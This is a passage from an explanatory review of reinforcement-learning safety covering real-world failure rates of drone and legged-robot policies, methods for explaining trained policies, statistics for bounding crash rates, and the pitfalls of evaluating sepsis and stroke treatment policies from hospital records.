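Policies for walking robots now also transfer to hardware without extra training. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a four-legged robot that followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller and recovered better from large disturbances. *LoComposition* (2026) tested another four-legged robot on steps and ramps, and counted every manual intervention as a failure. On the hardest course, a policy trained to save energy succeeded in four of five attempts, while a version without that objective failed all five.

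### How often the successful systems failed

Several of these teams did count failures:

| System | Real-world attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand, cube needing 15 rotations | Not stated | 60% solved |
| OpenAI's hand, cube needing 26 rotations | Not stated | 20% solved |
| Swift | 25 races | Won 15, lost 8 through collisions |
| Abu Dhabi drone, most reliable network | 43 flights | 88.4% successful |
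| Abu Dhabi drone, network that won the time trial | 7 flights | 5 successful |
| Energy-saving walking robot | 20 attempts on four courses | 19 successful |

The figures for the cube come from OpenAI's own announcement. None of these rates would be acceptable for a machine that flies near people. At a success rate of 88.4%, a company making 1,000 deliveries a day would have 116 daily failures. Racing drones take risks that a delivery drone wouldn't, so the figure is weak evidence of what a slower policy could achieve. The walking robot's result is better, but 20 attempts are too few to establish a low failure rate.

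Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of their reliable network's mishaps to development or hardware problems. A safety assessment still has to count these failures, because a falling drone is equally dangerous whether the policy or a cable caused the fall. The time-trial winner crashed twice, both times when hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. On other flights, a cable interfered with the camera and corrupted up to 75% of the images. In a race with several drones, their drone flew into another because it had no way to detect other drones.

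The same team also compared simulated and real flights, and found that the simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly. With every parameter varied by 30%, each of their networks succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, including the one that crashed in two of its seven real flights. The simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors the drone made when estimating its position from camera images, and those errors caused some of the real crashes. Engineers could therefore use such a simulator to predict how long a delivery will take, but they would need flights with the real camera to find out how often the drone crashes.

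## Explaining a trained policy's decisions

Flights with the real camera may show that the drone sometimes swerves towards a trunk, but they don't show why. Inspecting the policy network's weights doesn't help much either, because none of them is specific to trees.

### Why policies are harder to explain than classifiers

Even when both are neural networks, a policy's action is much harder to check than an image classifier's label, because the action's value depends on what happens later. People can usually check a label such as "landing pad" by looking at the photograph. But when a drone turns left at a tree, it may be avoiding a dead end 60 m ahead or making a mistake that does no harm until the battery runs low.

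The reasons for an action also lie partly in training. Suppose there were often gusts behind hedges in the training forests, so flights that braked near hedges earned more reward. PPO made braking there more likely and then discarded the records of those flights, leaving no record of the gusts in the network. An engineer who examines the network may discover that hedges cause braking, but has to study the simulator to find out why braking earned more reward and whether it still makes sense at a customer's site.

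*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the predictions of those outcomes separately. An explanation of one may not apply to another. In CoinRun, for example, the critic trained by Langosco and colleagues assigned high value to the end wall, but the policy moved the agent straight through it.

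How good an explanation has to be depends on its purpose:

- An operator who wants to predict the drone's next action needs an explanation that is usually right in ordinary conditions.
- An engineer looking for a fault can tolerate many wrong suggestions, because the simulator can test each one.
- A certifier deciding whether the drone may fly needs claims that hold in every situation it could meet, including rare ones.

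An explanation that is right 95% of the time could therefore help the operator a lot and still be almost useless to the certifier.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the output changes, and repeat for every patch. Suppose the network gives "turn left" a score of 3.0, which falls to 1.0 when a trunk is blurred and to 2.9 when a patch of sky is blurred. The map will show the trunk brightly and the sky faintly. Other versions calculate the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, or paint over whole objects.

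*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which introduced the blurring method for game-playing agents, reported that its saliency maps helped non-experts reason about the agents. Researchers soon used such maps to support claims about what agents had learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

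Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations drawn from saliency maps, using versions of two Atari games whose state they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a well-known explanation is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel. But the brightness changed with the tunnel's position when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, and it did not reappear in the matching place when they mirrored the whole scene, so the agent had not learned a general rule about aiming at tunnels.

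The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The maps had correctly suggested that the score mattered, but they could not show how the agent used it. The third explanation was that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

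These tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't show that every saliency map is misleading. They do support the researchers' conclusion that a map can suggest an explanation but can't confirm it. Another reason for caution is that blurring a patch may produce an image the game could never display, and the network's response to such an image may mean little.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a further reason from image classification. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them. If the drone's map highlights a trunk just before a swerve, an engineer should move the trunk in the simulator and check whether the swerve moves with it.

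### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to train something readable to imitate the network. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the nearest obstacle closer than 3 m?", in which each path ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that extracts a tree from a trained network:

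1. The network controls the agent for several episodes, and VIPER records each state along with the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training set from this record, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
3. A standard algorithm trains a tree on this set.
4. The new tree controls the agent for more episodes. For each state it reaches, VIPER records the action that the network would have chosen and adds it to the record.
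5. VIPER repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the best tree.

The tree has to take control in step 4 because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach, and it needs to learn what to do there. The weight of a state s in step 2 is

V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where the minimum is over all actions a. This is the difference between following the network and taking the worst available action first. In open air the two might be worth 100 and 98 points, for a weight of 2. Just before a trunk they might be worth 100 and −900, for a weight of 1,000, so VIPER picks that state 500 times as often. PPO does not learn Q-values, so for such policies VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead.

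The weighting makes the trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that won every point. DAGGER, an older method that ignores how much each mistake matters, needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. A three-node tree got a perfect score on CartPole. The tree for a running "cheetah" robot had 9,757 nodes and earned about 4% less reward than the network.

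People can't always understand such trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules behind a particular action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are not the best compromise between size and performance. Readability also depends on the inputs. The Pong tree received positions and speeds instead of the raw image, and a tree that tested individual pixels would be hard to read at any size. For the same reason, the drone's laser distances would suit a tree better than its camera images.

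### Why close agreement can mislead

Engineers often judge an extracted tree by its fidelity, the share of steps on which it chooses the same action as the network. Suppose fidelity is 99% and disagreements are independent. The chance that the two agree on all of 200 steps is then

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

At 50 decisions a second, 200 steps take four seconds. For a 99% chance of full agreement over that time, fidelity would have to be 99.995% per step.

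In practice, disagreements between the decision tree and the policy probably come in clusters, because a tree that differs from the policy at one moment is likely to differ at the next. Clustering leaves more flights without any disagreement, but it may concentrate the errors where they do the most harm. If the drone spends 1% of its time close to tree trunks, the decision tree could disagree with the policy throughout that time and still have a fidelity of 99%.

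Bastani and colleagues prove that an imitator with higher fidelity can perform much worse than one with lower fidelity. In a 100-move version of their example, the network walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect 300 points. An imitator that always goes left matches the network on 99 moves but misses the turn and earns nothing. One that always goes right matches it on only one move but earns more than 299 points at the other end.

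An extracted tree can also have faults that the original network lacks. In a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A verification program found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it, a mistake the original network did not make. After the researchers added one question to the top of the tree, the program proved that the new tree never loses that game.

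This repair worked because the tree itself would play the game. Engineers can likewise test and correct a tree that controls a drone, and ignore the network. But if the network controls the drone and the tree only describes the network, a fault in the tree may not exist in the network, and a proof about the tree does not apply to the drone.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the network's activations, the numbers that its hidden layers calculate from each image. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. They combined the activations of one layer into a few features and looked at the parts of game images that activated each feature most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws, enemies or the ends of platforms. The researchers then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered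 the critic's estimate of success.

The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it carried on as if the buzzsaw were gone and landed on it. In another level, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

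To check their reading of the network, the researchers edited its weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. They tested each version on 10,000 levels:

| Version | Levels failed because of a buzzsaw | Levels failed because of a left-moving enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| Network edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% |

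The edit had a large effect on how the agent handled buzzsaws and left its other abilities intact, which is far stronger evidence than a plausible picture. But making the buzzsaws actually invisible caused many more failures than the edit did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the researchers had not found.

Finding a feature in an agent's network does not reveal the agent's goal. One network trained on CoinRun had a coin detector that raised the critic's estimate of future reward, yet when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, CoinRun agents mostly ran past it.

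Hilton and colleagues could easily find interpretable features in only one of the network's five convolutional layers. Agents with more varied training also had more interpretable features. Two researchers judged, on average, about 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. Their judgements were subjective, and for one network, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call the link between variety and interpretability "highly unproven". If it holds, training the drone in more varied forests would also make its network easier to inspect.

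Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, in which the agent sometimes went to the top right corner instead of the cheese. They found that 11 of the 128 channels midway through the network tracked the cheese's position. Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that depth often sent the agent to a location they chose.

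They also replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred action at the key junction changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the preferred action should not have changed, but it did in 11% of cases. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so the network also contained mechanisms that nobody had identified.

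An agent may even form plans that its training method gives no reason to expect. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in the activations of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They showed that changing these plans altered what the agent did. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes similar findings from parallel work.

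Some researchers now search for features automatically using sparse autoencoders, which developers of language models had already adopted. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the policy's activations from a long list of possible features, with only a few active at a time. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to an agent that must discover a game's hidden rules, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies one to robots that follow written instructions. However, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that features in such robot policies need not correspond to clean concepts that carry over to other tasks.

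### Explaining a shield's risk judgements

For some purposes, engineers may not need to explain the policy at all. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the shield that blocks its unsafe actions. Their shield uses an MDP model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action a in each state s over the next h steps:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

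The sum covers all possible next states s′, and the last term is the risk that remains even if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. If flying ahead has a 10% chance of leading to a state with a risk of 0.6, and otherwise leads to states with no risk, its risk is 0.06, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 would block it.

A shield of this kind is a table of permitted actions and can have hundreds of thousands of entries. Rieder and colleagues turn it into explanations at three levels. In one example, a car is 4 m from an obstacle and an operator asks why it may not keep its speed:

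1. A decision tree classifies the state as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 m away.
2. A second tree gives the permitted actions. Only braking is allowed, because the distance is below 5 m.
3. A tree of possible futures shows that if the car kept its speed for one more step, it would hit the obstacle even if it then braked.

These are the sizes of the first two trees, in nodes, for a simulated highway:

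| Highway | Entries in the shield | One tree for the whole shield | Tree for states | Average tree for actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all, but splitting the explanation into levels helps a lot in the largest case.

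The tree for states classifies every state exactly as the shield does, so it has no fidelity problem. A reviewer can also compare its rules with known physics. For example, the delivery drone needs at least 11.25 m to stop from 15 m/s, so a rule that allowed full speed 10 m from a trunk would be an obvious mistake.

The method explains why an action is too risky, but not why the policy chose one permitted action over another. It also needs a model of the environment, and an error in that model will produce a clear explanation of a wrong judgement. To keep the trees small, people have to supply useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and left a study with users to future work.

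### Whether explanations help people

User studies are important because people are poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people single moments from the game, each with an explanation, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

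| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The researchers conclude that, across the goals, participants did better than chance only with the video. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People were often highly overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. The participants were members of the public who saw one moment at a time, so engineers with more material might do better. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to spot a drone's wrong goal from a saliency map.

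*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that explanations with no useful content satisfied people about as much as ones they could act on. High user ratings, such as those for the causal diagrams in *CausalXRL* (2026), are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works.

Results are better when researchers ask people to predict what an agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action much more accurately after reading explanations written by a language model, with no significant difference from explanations by human experts. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found a similar benefit for questions about teams of agents. These studies support giving explanations to operators, but predicting a typical action is much easier than predicting a rare failure.

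Understanding an agent better does not necessarily help people work with it. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had 38 people play a cooking game with a trained agent. One part of the agent chose a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another carried it out, so the game could announce the agent's actual choice without guessing at its reasons. These announcements did not significantly improve performance. Spoken ones also weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent, perhaps because a voice led them to expect a partner that could plan and cooperate. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

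### Whether a safety-critical policy must be interpretable

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She points out that an explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because then nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, users can't tell which cases it gets wrong, and engineers who find an error must troubleshoot two models. An interpretable model also makes it easier to consider outside information. For example, an operator who knows about a school fair beside the route could check whether the model's rules account for crowds.

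She also calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpretable results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. Three simple rules predicted whether someone would be arrested again as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that uses more than 130 factors.

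These examples concern predictions from tables of meaningful quantities, whereas the drone has to choose actions many times a second. Some control tasks do have simple solutions, as the three-node CartPole tree shows. But the cheetah robot's tree had almost 10,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read as a whole, and still did slightly worse than the network. *HypEMBER* (2026) describes another option, training the policy as a short polynomial formula with a neural network as the critic. The critic is needed only during training, so the machine in operation runs just the formula, which engineers can read and analyse.

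The opposing view is that testing and run-time limits matter more than understanding. A shield that keeps the drone away from people works whether or not anyone knows why the policy flew towards them. Rieder and colleagues therefore keep the neural policy to preserve performance and use the shield for safety. Readable policies can also have failures that are hard to find. All six CartPole policies that König and colleagues examined were decision trees, yet finding the failures in two of them took verification software and enormous numbers of simulated trials.

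However, a shield blocks only what its designers thought to forbid, and a test for a wrong goal covers only the cues they listed. Inspecting the network can suggest what is missing. For example, if engineers found a feature that responded to clearings and steered the drone off course, they would know which scenes to build next.

Test results and enforced limits should still count for more than inspection of the network when deciding whether to let the drone fly. The best inspections so far have left important mechanisms unidentified even in small game-playing networks, so finding no sign of dangerous behaviour is weak evidence that there is none. Rudin's advice to use a readable policy is sound wherever one performs as well as a network, because engineers can correct it directly and usually verify it more easily. For the drone, a short set of rules might determine when to take off, how fast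 to fly near people and when to abandon a landing, while a network steers between the trees.

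## Estimating how often the policy will fail

A readable rule for landing may make the drone safer, but whoever approves the drone still has to know how often it will crash. The most direct method is to fly it many times and count the crashes. If crashes are rare, this takes an enormous number of flights, and in medicine the equivalent trials can be unethical.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose every flight has the same probability p of a crash, and no flight affects another. The probability of n flights in a row without a crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record can't show that p is zero, but it can rule out values of p that would make such a record very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%:

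(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n the solution is close to p = 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the crash rate.

| Crash rate to rule out | Clean flights needed | Time at 1,000 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8 years |

If one of the flights ends in a crash, the last requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

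The calculation holds only if the test flights resemble the flights in service. Suppose strong wind affects 1% of deliveries and the drone crashes on 1% of those. Its true crash rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, but engineers who test only on calm days could record millions of flights without a crash. They also have to restart the count whenever they retrain the policy, because the earlier flights tested a different policy.

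Picking the best of several policies weakens the evidence too. Suppose engineers train 100 networks, each of which crashes on average on 4 flights in 1,000, and fly each one 1,000 times. There is an 84% chance that at least one network never crashes in its test. The formula would put that network's crash rate at no more than 3 in 1,000, which is below the true rate. The engineers need to test the chosen network again on new flights.

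The simulator used to train the racing drone Swift could run 3 million one-minute flights in about three days. But those flights would only measure the crash rate in simulation, and the team that won in Abu Dhabi found that their simulator predicted crashes poorly. Simulated flights are more useful for finding out which conditions cause crashes than for estimating how often crashes happen.

### Looking for hazards phase by phase

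RL-STPA, the method that Senczyszyn and colleagues published in April 2026, organises this search. It adapts system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, which treats accidents as failures of control and not just as chains of broken parts. Ordinary STPA examines each control action in a system diagram. A neural network has no such diagram, so RL-STPA examines what the policy does in each part of its mission:

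1. Engineers name the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the delivery drone the hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the target and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.
2. They split the mission into phases. The drone's are take-off and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Training still covers the whole mission, but each phase gets its own tests.
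3. For each phase they list the ways an action could be unsafe. The drone might not avoid a tree at all, swerve when there is no tree, swerve too late, or swerve too weakly.
4. They disturb the simulation. The suggested ranges include blocking up to half of the sensor's view, delaying motor responses by up to five time steps, and wind of up to 40 mph (18 m/s).
5. They turn the failures into operating limits or changes to the reward and training, then repeat the analysis.

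Senczyszyn and colleagues report results for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone had to get past a tree to a target on the other side:

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees close together and no wind, the drone's success rate was 90%. Even with one tree and no wind, it always reached the target but sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m. The researchers attribute most of the failures to the drone steering too weakly or too strongly.

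A single success rate for the mission would hide this. If 1% of deliveries took place in a 9 m/s wind and all the rest succeeded, the overall rate would be 99.55%, even though the drone would fail on 45% of its windy flights.

Senczyszyn and colleagues made too few flights to justify their conclusion that the drone is safe in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. All 20 flights in the windless test succeeded, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. If the 4.5 m/s result also comes from 20 flights, one of them failed, and the failure rate could be as high as 22%. The results are still good evidence that wind is a hazard.

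The researchers then added 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. They do not report whether these changes helped. They acknowledge that RL-STPA offers no formal guarantee, may miss rare failures, and depends on how faithful the simulator is.

### Learning treatment from hospital records

For many medical decisions, researchers have neither a million trials nor a realistic simulator. A well-known example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when, but nobody could let an untrained policy experiment on patients to find out.

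In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn a policy from past treatment instead. They used the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston and divided each into four-hour steps. An algorithm grouped the patients' measurements at each step into 750 states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. They estimated the transition probabilities of an MDP by counting how often each action led from one state to another, and then computed the MDP's best policy.

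The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. This measures what matters most to the patient, but it makes learning difficult because one result is the only feedback on a dozen or more decisions, and many patients would have lived or died whatever the dose.

The researchers then estimated how well the policy would have done on about 79,000 admissions to other hospitals. They put its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. If m is the share of patients who die, and discounting is ignored, the value is

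100(1 − m) − 100m = 100 − 200m

so these figures correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. The researchers discounted later rewards slightly, which would make both death rates lower still. They also reported that patients whose doses were closest to the policy's recommendations had the lowest mortality. On average, the policy gave less fluid than the doctors and used vasopressors more often.

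No patient was treated using this policy. The claimed benefit therefore depends entirely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from decisions made under a different policy.

### Reweighting other people's decisions

The AI Clinician study used a form of importance weighting. The idea is to find records in which the doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, and to count them more heavily to make up for the ones that are missing. The weight of a record is

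w = [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂)] × …

where π is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action and β is the probability that the doctors would. The estimated value of the policy is the average of w times the return over all records.

Suppose the policy always gives a drug at both of two steps, while doctors give it half the time at each. Of 400 patients, about 100 receive it twice. Each of their records has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, and the other records have a weight of zero. The 100 patients therefore stand in for all 400, and if the doctors chose at random, the estimate will be about right.

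With 20 steps the method breaks down. If doctors choose the policy's action half the time, the chance that a record matches the policy throughout is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

Most hospital databases would contain no such record. If a set of 3,855 patients included one, and that patient survived, the estimated value would be 1,050,000 × 100 / 3,855, or about 27,000, although the maximum possible value is 100. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This gives an estimate of exactly 100, which looks more reasonable but still depends on one patient.

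Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming that the policy would take its preferred action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so that no weight would be exactly zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement cuts a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

Importance weighting also requires the records to contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look grey and clammy, but don't record how the patients look. High doses will then appear to cause deaths that were due to the patients' condition. This is called confounding, and no statistical test on the records can rule it out.

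### How a policy of giving no treatment came out ahead

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, demonstrated these problems on sepsis records from the same Boston database. Their paper came out before the AI Clinician study, and Komorowski and Celi were among its authors. They trained their own policy and checked how many of the 3,855 test patients could contribute to its estimated value:

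| Records | Patients | Average length in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 |
| Treatment always matches the doctors' most common choice | 167 | 6 |
| Treatment always matches the learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |

The estimate for the learned policy relied on 25 patients with unusually short stays. Even for a policy built to be as close as possible to normal practice, the estimate could use only 4% of the data.

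With one version of the weighting, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy. The only records that match this policy come from patients who received neither, and most of them needed neither because they were less ill. The method then uses their high survival rate as an estimate for all patients.

Comparing doses with outcomes was no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the doses agreed, but this is weak support for the policy because one that chose doses at random produced much the same curve, as did one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones, so nearly any policy appears to do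 best where doctors gave small doses. The AI Clinician study had used a similar comparison as supporting evidence.

The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated a higher value for treatments doctors had rarely tried. The recommendations were unstable too. When the researchers regrouped the measurements into 100 states from a different random starting point, the new policy matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

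When hospital records are used to evaluate a policy, Gottesman and colleagues recommend checking how many patients contribute substantially to the estimate, keeping the policy close to what doctors already do, and asking clinicians to examine the states and the recommendations. A policy that allows several acceptable treatments is also easier to evaluate than one that specifies a single dose, because more records are compatible with it.

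### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the published system in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the system's own results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the evaluation ignores difficult cases, because when a policy departs from the doctors' treatment of a dying patient, that patient's record gets almost no weight. They also objected to the four-hour time steps. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. The record may then show a normal average pressure alongside a dose of vasopressor, and a policy could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

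Their other main objection was that without a short-term reward for keeping blood pressure at a safe level, the policy cannot learn how the drugs relate to blood pressure. In their reconstruction, the policy recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

In a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) noted that this reconstruction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The objection is fair, because one patient's chart from a different model is weak evidence about the original. They also defended the reward, and on this point their reply is more convincing than the criticism. Trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and treatments that improve short-term measurements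 have sometimes made long-term survival worse. A bonus for normal blood pressure could therefore have created the same kind of problem as the drone's progress bonus.

Komorowski and colleagues are less convincing on the evaluation. They explain that the no-drug policy scores well because the weighting keeps only the healthiest patients, and say that this can't be true of their own policy, which gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. But by their own explanation, the method can rank a dangerous policy above normal care. A policy that gives more drugs can also be judged on a small and unusual group of patients, as Gottesman and colleagues found with their own policy.

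The reply also points out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This makes the individual recommendations less unusual but doesn't make the estimate reliable. If doctors agreed with the policy 5% of the time at each of 14 steps, the chance of a complete match would be less than one in a million billion. In a further check, simulated patients died at almost exactly the observed rate of 22.5%, but the simulation used the doctors' own policy, so it shows little about what would happen under a different one.

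Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that needed prospective trials.

### When the reward measures how ill the patient was

Later methods do not need complete matches. Fitted Q-evaluation uses the Bellman equation to train a network to estimate Q(s,a) for a fixed policy. It learns from single steps, so a record can be useful even if the doctors and the policy agreed only once. However, its estimates are less reliable for actions that doctors rarely took in similar situations.

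*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) applied this method to the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs that help prevent further clots. Although each record had only two decisions, importance weighting would have been unusable, with an effective sample of 0.21%, or about 94 patients. The learning algorithm's own estimates of its policies' values were no better, at 5 to 131 times the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

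Fitted Q-evaluation seemed to show a small but clear improvement over the doctors. However, the reward came mainly from a disability score three months after the stroke, where 0 means no symptoms and 6 means death. That score depends heavily on the severity of the stroke. Rhee trained a second model to predict the score from each patient's initial condition, without treatment information, and rewarded the policy for the difference between the predicted and actual scores.

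Suppose a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3, and a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 2. A reward based on the final score favours the mild-stroke patient's result, although that patient did worse than predicted. The adjusted reward favours the severe-stroke patient's result because it was better than predicted.

| Reward | Estimated improvement over doctors | p-value |
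|---|---|---|
| Based on final disability | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Both parts adjusted for the patient's initial condition | 0.0025 | 0.29 |

After the adjustment, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the same was true for disability after one year. A standard check for unrecorded influences on treatment had rated the 0.0101 result as robust, but that check does not examine the reward.

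The adjustment could also remove part of a real benefit, but Rhee estimates this loss at 27% at most, too little to explain a fall of 75%. The study is a preprint by one author at a company, based on one country's registry, so other researchers need to repeat it. A reviewer of the sepsis system should still look for the fault Rhee describes, because 90-day survival also depends on how ill the patient was on arrival.

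### What clinical trials have added

A randomised trial avoids confounding because chance, not the patient's condition, decides who gets which treatment. The ARISE FLUIDS trial tested something close to the AI Clinician's general advice. Its protocol, *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, assigned patients either to stop fluids and start vasopressors early, or to receive more fluid first and vasopressors later if necessary. Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS* describes the patients as adults in emergency departments with early septic shock, a form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, who had already received one to two litres of fluid.

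Survival after 90 days was similar in both groups, according to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand's announcement, *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*. Early vasopressors did reduce the share of patients with fluid on the lungs, from 5.0% to 0.6%.

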